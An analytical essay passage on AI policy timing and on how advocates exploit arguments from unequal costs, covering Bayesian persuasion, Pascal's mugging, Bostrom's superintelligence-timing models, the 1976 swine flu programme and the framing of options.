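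This is a good argument for monitoring and trained inspectors. It is a weaker argument for the powers themselves, because a government could misuse an off switch, and opponents of a halt may reasonably suspect that the people building the switch intend to use it.

Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, says that Congress left social media companies to regulate themselves and that this failed. Ord writes in his Forethought essay that ministers who would rather assume AI will come late are like a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

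The main argument for waiting is that an early law may be bad and hard to replace. Bullock called the Great American AI Act, the discussion draft behind the original FRONTIER Act, the best federal framework anyone had proposed. He still thought it would do more harm than good as written, because it would override so many state AI laws. The override would last three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

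The effect of a three-year override depends on when AI arrives. If such a law had passed in mid-2027, the override would have lasted until mid-2030, covering the rest of the first peak in the example, or 42 percent of the probability. If AI arrived in that period, states could not have corrected a weak federal law when it mattered most. If AI arrived late, the override would have ended long before. Someone who expects AI to come late could therefore accept the bargain, while someone who thinks it may come early should want strong federal rules in return. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws.

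A weak law, even a well-meant one, can also use up the political attention needed to pass a stronger one. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, fears that Anthropic's draft could forestall stronger regulation later.

Acting too soon can also damage credibility, as Clark and Ord both fear. The best available test is the aftermath of SB 1047, which only partly supports that fear. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that later state bills emphasized transparency more and liability less, partly because of the controversy. Supporters therefore lost something they wanted. But all three states with AI safety laws passed theirs after the veto, and two years later the SAFE AI Act includes liability again. The setback seems to have been temporary, although it might have lasted much longer if AI progress had slowed.

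The two sides are partly talking about different things. The danger of getting stuck with bad law comes mostly from detailed requirements and clauses that stop other governments from acting, while the need to start early applies mostly to people, standards and legal authority. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that supports the FRONTIER Act, says in a statement published by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and freezing them won't work. He prefers independent verifiers who are accountable for results, but those verifiers would also need years to become good at the job.

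Congress could therefore fund CAISI's staff first, grant emergency powers as soon as a law passes, and leave the detailed tests to regulations that expire unless someone renews them. The agency itself should outlast those regulations, because if AI arrives late, public attention may have faded by 2030, and a government that let its testers go would have to train new ones before the second peak.

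## How interested parties can exploit arguments from unequal costs

An argument from unequal costs can justify acting on a probability that would otherwise seem too low. For example, the foundation should choose its early plan over its late one when the chance of early arrival is 30 percent. The reasoning is sound, but it also helps anyone who wants money, new rules or freedom from rules and can't show that the outcome their case depends on is likely. They only need to persuade people that one mistake would be much worse than the other, and nobody has observed most of the costs they would be comparing.

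### What a lower threshold is worth to a persuader

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict as often as possible. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least 50 percent likely. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report the result honestly, and the judge knows the design of the investigation. If the investigation always found the truth, the judge would convict 30 percent of defendants. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60 percent of defendants, although she knows that 70 percent of all defendants are innocent.

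Someone who wants a government to prepare for early AI can do the same. Let $p$ be the probability the government gives to early arrival, and $t$ the higher probability at which it would act. The persuader funds a study that always gives a warning if AI is coming early, and gives a false warning with probability $f$ if it is coming late. After a warning, a rational government's probability of early arrival is

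$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}$$

The persuader wants as many warnings as possible, so he raises $f$ until this probability falls to exactly $t$. The denominator of the fraction is the total chance of a warning, so the government acts with probability $p/t$.

No other study could do better. A rational listener's beliefs after seeing the evidence must average out to what she believed before, $p$. If she acts with probability $A$, and her belief is at least $t$ whenever she acts, then $A \times t$ can't exceed $p$.

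| Threshold, with a starting probability of 10% | Best false-alarm rate for the persuader | How often the government acts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11% | 20% |
| 25% | 33% | 40% |
| 15% | 63% | 67% |
| 10% or lower | No study needed | 100% |

Halving the threshold from 50 to 25 percent doubles the persuader's success rate, so he has as much reason to influence the government's view of the costs as to influence its forecast.

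The method works just as well for someone who wants the government to do nothing. Suppose the government puts the probability of early AI at $p = 30$ percent and acts if that probability is at least $t = 25$ percent. An opponent of action can fund a study that always gives a reassuring result if AI is coming late, and gives one just under 78 percent of the time if AI is coming early. A reassuring result then lowers the government's probability to just below 25 percent, so it doesn't act. The opponent can keep the government inactive with a probability of up to $(1-p)/(1-t)$, or 93 percent.

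A skewed study doesn't by itself make a rational listener worse off. Suppose the foundation can choose only its early or late plan and starts with a 10 percent probability that AI comes early. Without a study, it chooses the late plan, with an expected regret of 0.1 × 60 = 6. With the persuader's study, it switches to the early plan 40 percent of the time, and AI comes late in three quarters of those cases, so its expected regret is 0.3 × 20, which is also 6. The study could have lowered the foundation's expected regret, but the persuader's skew removed that benefit.

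A false belief about the costs can make the foundation's decisions worse. Suppose both mistakes have a regret of 20, so the right threshold is 50 percent, but the persuader has convinced the foundation that one of them has a regret of 60. Without the study, the foundation's expected regret would be 0.1 × 20 = 2. With the study, the foundation acts on 40 percent of occasions, and its expected regret rises to 6. A listener should therefore check claims about costs at least as carefully as claims about dates.

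The model assumes that the persuader can't hide or distort a result. This is roughly true of clinical trials, which researchers must register before they enrol anyone, but much less true of a think tank, which can choose not to publish a disappointing report. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a persuader never gains more from other kinds of communication with a rational listener, so 40 percent is the upper limit. No such limit applies when the listener forgets that unfavourable studies may exist.

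Raising the threshold reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The economist Robertson studied a judge who minds convicting an innocent person more than she values a just verdict. He found that the prosecutor still gains even if her aversion is extreme, as long as the prosecutor doesn't underestimate it. If the prosecutor does underestimate it, his evidence falls short of her threshold and has no effect.

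A better defence is for the government to increase its spending in proportion to the probability. The persuader profits because the government spends nothing at 24 percent and the full amount at 25. With proportional spending, a skewed study would raise spending in some cases and lower it in others, so he would gain nothing on average. Splitting a budget, as the foundation can when returns diminish, therefore also protects against manipulation.

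A listener can also defend herself by looking for one more piece of evidence after being persuaded. The study that best serves the persuader leaves the listener exactly at her threshold, where even a little independent information can change her decision.

An official can also listen to both AI companies and their critics, but she can't assume that this will reveal the truth. In an experiment reported in Wu and Ye's *Competition in Persuasion*, a single persuader used noisy evidence, as the theory predicts, and listeners followed his suggestions. Two competing persuaders revealed more in total. But Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, show that competition can either increase or reduce the information revealed. According to Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, a listener can even be worse off with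 more persuaders when it is expensive to disclose verifiable evidence.

### Counting only one mistake

The simplest way to exploit unequal costs is to describe one mistake vividly and leave out the other. Technology executives have come close to this when defending their spending on data centres. In July 2024 an analyst asked Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, about the return on its AI investment, given that the industry might soon have built too much. According to Sherwood News, Pichai replied that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that Alphabet had spent \$13.2 billion on capital investment that quarter, 91 percent more than a year before.

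Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that it would be "very unfortunate" if Meta misspent a couple of hundred billion dollars, but that moving too slowly was the greater risk. If superintelligence turned out to be possible in three years and Meta had planned for five, he said, the company would be out of position for the most important technology in history (Smith, 2025). Meta spent \$72.2 billion on capital investment in 2025, and by April 2026 it planned to spend \$125 billion to \$145 billion in 2026 (Gerut, 2026).

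"Risk" can mean the probability of a mistake, the damage it would do, or the two multiplied together, and neither executive said which he meant. Zuckerberg did put a rough figure on one mistake, so an investor can work out how much the other would have to cost and dispute the result. If superintelligence has a 25 percent chance of arriving within three years, being unprepared for it would have to cost Meta more than \$600 billion to justify risking \$200 billion. At 10 percent, it would have to cost more than \$1.8 trillion.

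A month later, on Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), Zuckerberg said that if superintelligence took longer, the company would use the extra computers for its existing business, and at worst would build new infrastructure more slowly for a while. If Meta could recover half of the \$200 billion that way, both break-even figures would halve. The analyst Brent Thill similarly told Fortune (2026) that plenty of other buyers would want any surplus capacity.

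This is a good reply for one company that overbuilds alone. But if AI disappoints, its competitors will also have spare computers and few people will want to buy them, so a data centre's resale value will be lowest when its owner needs to sell it. Pichai himself has conceded that the industry sometimes overshoots "collectively", in Business Chief's *CEO Sundar Pichai Says No Firm is Safe in AI Market Shakeout*.

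Surveys can also leave out one of the two mistakes. Cisco, which sells networking equipment, found that 67 percent of chief executives worry about investing too little in AI, up from 57 percent a year earlier (Davison (2026), in *CEOs want to ramp up their AI spending as FOMO kicks on*). That number means little without the share who worry about investing too much.

The usual political version of this argument is that a race with China leaves no time for rules. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. The next month, OpenAI told the White House that the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers had free access to data and American companies couldn't train on copyrighted works. Companies that make such arguments often have a direct interest in the result. Meta has created four political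 action committees to fight state AI regulation and planned to spend \$65 million on them in 2026, according to Platformer.

Losing the race may well be a serious mistake, but few rules would cause it. Whether a particular rule would depends on how long it would delay American companies compared with how far ahead they are. Suppose the lead is equally likely to be any length up to six months. A rule that causes a two-week delay has about an 8 percent chance of using up the lead, and one that causes a three-month delay has a 50 percent chance. Some rules could even protect the lead. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. A security requirement that prevented the theft might be worth several weeks of delay.

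People who want to slow AI down can also ignore one of the two mistakes, by treating a pause as though it would harm no one. They may have commercial reasons as well. When industry leaders called for a slower pace in September 2026, some investors thought guardrails could ultimately benefit the AI sector, according to Reuters' *Analysis-Investors nervous about AI spending slowdown after industry warnings* (2026).

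Readers can check any advocate's argument by asking for the costs of both mistakes in the same units, and who would bear each cost. An advocate who can describe the cost of only one mistake has not yet made an argument from unequal costs.

### Letting a vast loss decide everything

Philosophers call an extreme version of the argument "Pascal's mugging". An unarmed stranger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back tomorrow with an enormous reward. Pascal doesn't believe him, but however small a probability Pascal assigns to the promise, the stranger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look worthwhile.

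The threshold formula has the same weakness. If being unprepared is a billion times as bad as preparing needlessly, the threshold is about one in a billion. No realistic evidence could lower anyone's probability below that, so the conclusion no longer depends on evidence.

One response is to ignore any probability below some cutoff, but a company could then divide a large risk into thousands of tiny ones and ignore them all. Another is to limit how much any outcome can count, but then beyond some point it hardly matters how many more people die. People who give AI catastrophe a 10 or 20 percent chance don't need to settle how to treat tiny probabilities, because at those odds the argument from unequal costs works even with stakes of ordinary size.

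A more practical objection is that both sides can usually claim vast stakes. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a worldwide ban on advanced AI because they think it would almost certainly kill everyone. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom replies that everyone alive will die without superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure ageing and disease. He compares building one to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

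His first model compares building superintelligence now with never building it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that they would have 1,400 if medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If $x$ is the chance that AI kills everyone, building it gives people more years when

$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40$$

which holds for any risk below 97 percent. Most of that figure comes from the 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent.

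Bostrom assumes a good chance of an enormous benefit and states his assumptions openly, so his argument is not a Pascal's mugging. He counts only people alive today. In his 2003 article *Astronomical Waste*, he counted everyone who might ever live and concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. The two articles support opposite conclusions mainly because they count different people.

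Bostrom then allows for delay, during which safety research reduces the risk. Let $m_0$ be the yearly chance of death before superintelligence, $m_1$ the chance afterwards, and $r$ the rate at which the risk from AI falls. Waiting is worthwhile until that risk has fallen to

$$\frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + r}$$

If research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, people should launch when the chance of extinction falls to about 19 percent, however high it started. If research removes half of the remaining risk each year, they should wait until the chance of extinction is about 3 percent.

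The answer depends heavily on $m_0$, the annual risk of death, which Bostrom sets at 2.5 percent, or one in 40. That fits an average of 40 remaining years if people are equally likely to die at any age. But most deaths come late in life, and the 170,000 people who die each day add up to only about 0.75 percent of the world's population a year. With the actual death rate, the 19 percent falls to about 6 percent for a launch in the next few years. People alive today would therefore lose roughly a third as much from a short pause as his simple model implies.

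Even so, about 62 million people would die during a year's delay. If superintelligence would have saved them all, which is the assumption most favorable to speed, the delay benefits people alive today only if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than about three quarters of a percentage point. It would be more useful for advocates of speed and of delay to say whether they think a particular pause would achieve that than for each to name a larger catastrophe.

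Bostrom doesn't claim his models settle policy. In many of his later models, the best course is to reach the necessary ability quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it fully. He also lists many ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early and leave people less willing to pause again, it might move the work to less careful countries, or it might become permanent.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticized the strong form of the precautionary principle, which tells governments to avoid any action that might cause serious harm, even without proof that it would. He argued that regulation, inaction and everything in between might cause serious harm, so the principle forbids all of them. In his view, people find it helpful only because they notice some dangers and overlook others, such as the deaths that a banned medicine would have prevented.

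Sunstein's critics replied that he had attacked a version of the precautionary principle that few people need to defend. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner restricts the principle to cases where nobody has reliable probabilities, some options could end in disaster, and people care little about what they might gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees. Daniel Steel, another philosopher, requires that the standard that recommends a precaution not also rule it out. Sunstein himself accepts special precautions against catastrophe when the probabilities are unknown.

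The two sides of the AI debate disagree about Gardiner's third condition. Someone who thinks human life is going tolerably well can accept it, and may then be willing to give up almost anything to avoid the worst outcome. Bostrom can't accept it, because he thinks the cautious option guarantees that everyone now alive will die. So they can't use the principle to settle their dispute until they agree on how good the future would be without superintelligence.

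When an advocate on either side cites vast stakes, planners can ask two questions. The first is how much the proposed action would change the probability of the disaster, which can't be inferred from the disaster's size. The second is how low the probability could be before the advocate would no longer want to act. If they would act at any probability, their case doesn't rest on evidence about AI.

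### Presenting a planning date as a prediction

If being late is three times as bad as being early, a planner should be ready by the date when there is a 25 percent chance that AI has arrived. People can easily start calling this the date when AI will arrive, especially if an early date attracts money.

Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accused people in AI of something similar in *The AI Timelines Scam* (2019). She argued that short timelines bring in more funding than long ones, and that social pressure discouraged people from criticising short timelines. She compared the situation with earlier waves of AI excitement that ended in disappointment.

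One reader replied that timelines can look distorted when people are merely planning sensibly. Someone who doesn't know when a disaster will come may prepare for the early case first, because they would have more time to prepare for the late one. Another reader answered that people should work out the possible outcomes and their probabilities before weighing how bad each would be. Both are right, because how bad each mistake would be should influence what people do first but not the probability they report.

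Events since 2019 also count against the idea that short timelines were mostly hype, since Todd found that AI progressed faster than most recent forecasts predicted. This doesn't show that Taylor was wrong about the incentives, because people can have bad reasons for a forecast that turns out to be accurate.

Philosophers have debated since the 1950s whether the consequences of a mistake may affect what scientists assert. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that they must, because evidence never proves a hypothesis completely. A scientist therefore has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a machine stamps belt buckles correctly.

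Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should report probabilities and let each user decide, rather than accept or reject hypotheses themselves. The same batch of polio vaccine might be good enough for monkeys and too risky for children, so no single verdict on it could suit everybody. Rudner had expected this answer, and argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 20 percent has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 20 percent.

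Rudner is right that forecasters can't avoid judgement. They still have to decide how long to check a model before publishing it, which depends on how bad an error would be. But Jeffrey's advice suits AI timelines better because their users differ so much. A student choosing a degree and a government building a secure data centre need to plan for different dates, even when they use the same forecast.

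Mixing costs into a forecast also causes people to count them twice. Suppose a forecaster thinks early arrival has a 30 percent chance, but gives it triple weight because it would be worse. The weights are then 0.9 for early arrival and 0.7 for the alternative, so she reports 56 percent. The foundation treats this as her probability and applies its own costs, which already make one mistake three times as bad as the other. It chooses the early plan based on the 56 percent figure, although the mixed plan is best at 30 percent.

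Mark Zuckerberg's October 2025 remarks show how a company can present a plan so that listeners can disagree with it without mistaking it for a forecast. He said that people's timelines for superintelligence ranged from a few years to seven or longer, and that Meta would build early to be "prepared for the most optimistic cases".

When a forecaster isn't so open, their past errors offer some evidence of how they weigh the two mistakes. *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss*, by Graham Elliott, Ivana Komunjer and Allan Timmermann (2005), gives a method for working out which costs would make a set of forecasts rational. Economists usually assume that a forecaster treats both errors alike, and call the forecasts irrational if they lean one way. The paper applied its method to forecasts of government budget deficits by the International Monetary Fund and the OECD,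 and found that allowing for unequal costs could change whether the forecasts were judged rational.

In the simplest case, the harm from an error is proportional to its size, and the method is mostly counting. Suppose someone gave dates for 40 AI milestones and 10 of them happened by the stated date. The forecaster behaved like someone who names the 25th percentile, and so like someone who thinks a date that is too late does three times as much harm as one that is too early. With only 40 forecasts, the true ratio could plausibly be anything from 1.6 to 7.6.

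The method can't easily distinguish a cautious forecaster from a mistaken one, because someone who is too excited about AI would produce the same record. It helps to check whether the errors follow a pattern the forecaster could have noticed, since unequal costs don't excuse ignoring available information. The method also can't test forecasts of transformative AI itself, which will arrive only once.

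It is easier to ask for the median and the 10th and 90th percentiles, and then ask whether any of them would change if being unprepared were less harmful, since none of them should.

### Bundling choices that could be separate

In early 1976, a flu virus that seemed related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one of them. Nobody knew whether it would spread. In March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. No pandemic came, but more than 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when officials stopped the programme because about one recipient in 100,000 was developing Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis.

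Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg investigated the decision for the health secretary who took office the following year. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), they criticised officials for deciding more than they had to, too early. Manufacturers had to start at once for the country to have a vaccine by autumn, but nobody had to decide in March whether to inject it. The government could have made the vaccine, stored it, and waited to see whether the virus appeared anywhere else.

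Invented numbers show how a bundle can hide a weak part:

| Policy | Gain if a pandemic comes | Gain if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Make the vaccine and store it | 36 | −1 |
| Make it and vaccinate everyone at once | 45 | −5 |

The full programme is better than doing nothing if the chance of a pandemic is above 5/50, or 10 percent. At 15 percent, its supporters could truthfully say that the costs favour it. But storing the vaccine would be better still, with an expected gain of 4.6 points against 2.5 for the full programme. Storing is better than doing nothing if the chance is above 1/37, or about 3 percent. Vaccinating at once instead of storing the vaccine would gain another 9 points in a pandemic and lose another 4 without one, so it is the better choice only if the chance is above 4/13, or about 31 percent.

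Officials had a serious reason to prefer vaccinating at once. They feared that flu would spread across the country faster than doctors could give injections, and that people would need about two weeks to become immune. In the table, this is the difference between 45 and 36. If a late campaign would save only 10, vaccinating at once would be right if the chance of a pandemic were above about 10 percent. The officials' mistake was that they didn't make this comparison or name any event that would make the government reconsider.

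AI policies often come in bundles. The discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have combined federal rules with an override of state laws, so supporters of the rules had to decide whether to accept the override. Clark's list of no-regret measures included both chip factories and independent testing of AI. On the other side, a campaigner who argues that governments need the ability to halt AI may slide into arguing that they should halt it now. Opponents also use bundles when they attack the most expensive part of a proposal as if the rest depended on it.

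Some bundles are legitimate. A testing rule is useless without trained testers, and legislators may need a compromise to get enough votes. Analysts can check a bundle by calculating a threshold for each part, assuming the others go ahead. Any part that fails should have a separate defence, such as the votes it brings.

### Changing the list of options

Henry Kissinger joked in his memoirs that officials like to give a policymaker three choices (nuclear war, present policy and surrender) so that the one they want is the only sensible one. This trick works whatever decision rule the policymaker follows, because even a perfect rule can only be applied to the options someone has listed.

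The swine flu decision may have suffered from a missing option. The memo that reached the White House set out four courses of action, from doing nothing to a nationwide programme that combined public and private efforts. It did not include making the vaccine and stockpiling it, although at least one outside adviser had raised the idea. The omission may not have been intended to mislead the president. David Sencer, who wrote the memo and ran the Center for Disease Control, was convinced that a stockpile would come too late.

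By the foundation's figures, if the mixed plan is ruled out, the late plan is best when the chance of early AI is 20 percent, and the early plan is best when it is 40 percent. People who want the foundation to plan only for early AI and people who want it to ignore early AI therefore both have a reason to call the mixed plan unrealistic.

Bostrom's models show how large the effect can be. Suppose AI would have a 50 percent chance of killing everyone if people launched it today, and research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year. With his assumptions, the options compare like this:

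| Option | Expected years of life left |
|---|---|
| Never launch | 40 |
| Launch now | 700 |
| Wait about nine years, then launch | 910 |

A reader who saw only the first two rows would conclude that people should hurry. Bostrom includes the third row, but someone who quotes only his 97 percent figure leaves it out. A campaigner who offers a choice between a permanent ban and an uncontrolled race makes the same omission to support the opposite conclusion.

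Under minimax regret, an advocate can also change how the plans rank by adding one that nobody will choose, because its presence can raise the regret of the others. For this reason, claims about what an all-out national effort could achieve are suspect when nobody has a budget or staff for such an effort.

Decision-makers can check whether any rejected plan affects the ranking, and can ask people who disagree with the advocate to add plans before anyone scores the options. They should also ask whether a smaller, later or reversible version of the winning plan would do better.

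### When the advocate may be right

Having a motive to make an argument doesn't make the argument wrong. Superintelligence may come soon even though Meta would profit if it did, and people may have good reason for the fear that helps safety organisations raise money. Nearly everyone who knows much about AI has something to gain or lose from how people see it, so ignoring all interested parties would leave hardly anyone to ask. Listeners can make better use of motives by letting them guide what to check first.

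The AI Futures Project's post of November 2026 forecasts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and calls for an industry pause followed by an international agreement. A suspicious reader might think the forecasters wanted a pause and chose a date to support it.

Their record gives some evidence against this. In December 2025 the group moved its forecasts later, which made a pause look less urgent, and it has reported that its August forecasts missed the recent acceleration.

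Readers can also check the calculation. METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the doubling in Anthropic's pace to AI. In proportional terms that gives $2^{0.8}$, or about 1.7, the figure Lifland and colleagues use. But METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the total increase in pace were as low as a factor of 1.3. AI's contribution would then be $1.3^{0.8}$, or about 1.2, the same figure Lifland and colleagues use in one of their calculations for May. In that case, AI's effect on research wouldn't have grown in six months, and much of the reason for expecting a superhuman researcher in 2027 would disappear.

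The post gives several forecasts. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement along a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's own figures for how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027, and extending what staff say about their productivity gives mid-2028. Adding METR's November estimate to the group's existing model gives February 2027, but the date gets later if the model must also match the slower pace in May. These methods aren't independent, since most of them rely on recent data from the same company, but a reader can reject one and see how much the others move. The forecasters say they wrote quickly and may have made errors, and they ask for corrections.

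The case for a pause rests on both the date and the group's view that companies are not on track to control such an AI, which the timelines model doesn't address. Someone could accept every date in the post and oppose a pause because they expect the AI to be easy to control, or because they think Chinese developers would carry on. A person who thinks the dates are five years too early could still want a pause if they expect the control problem to take much longer than that to solve.
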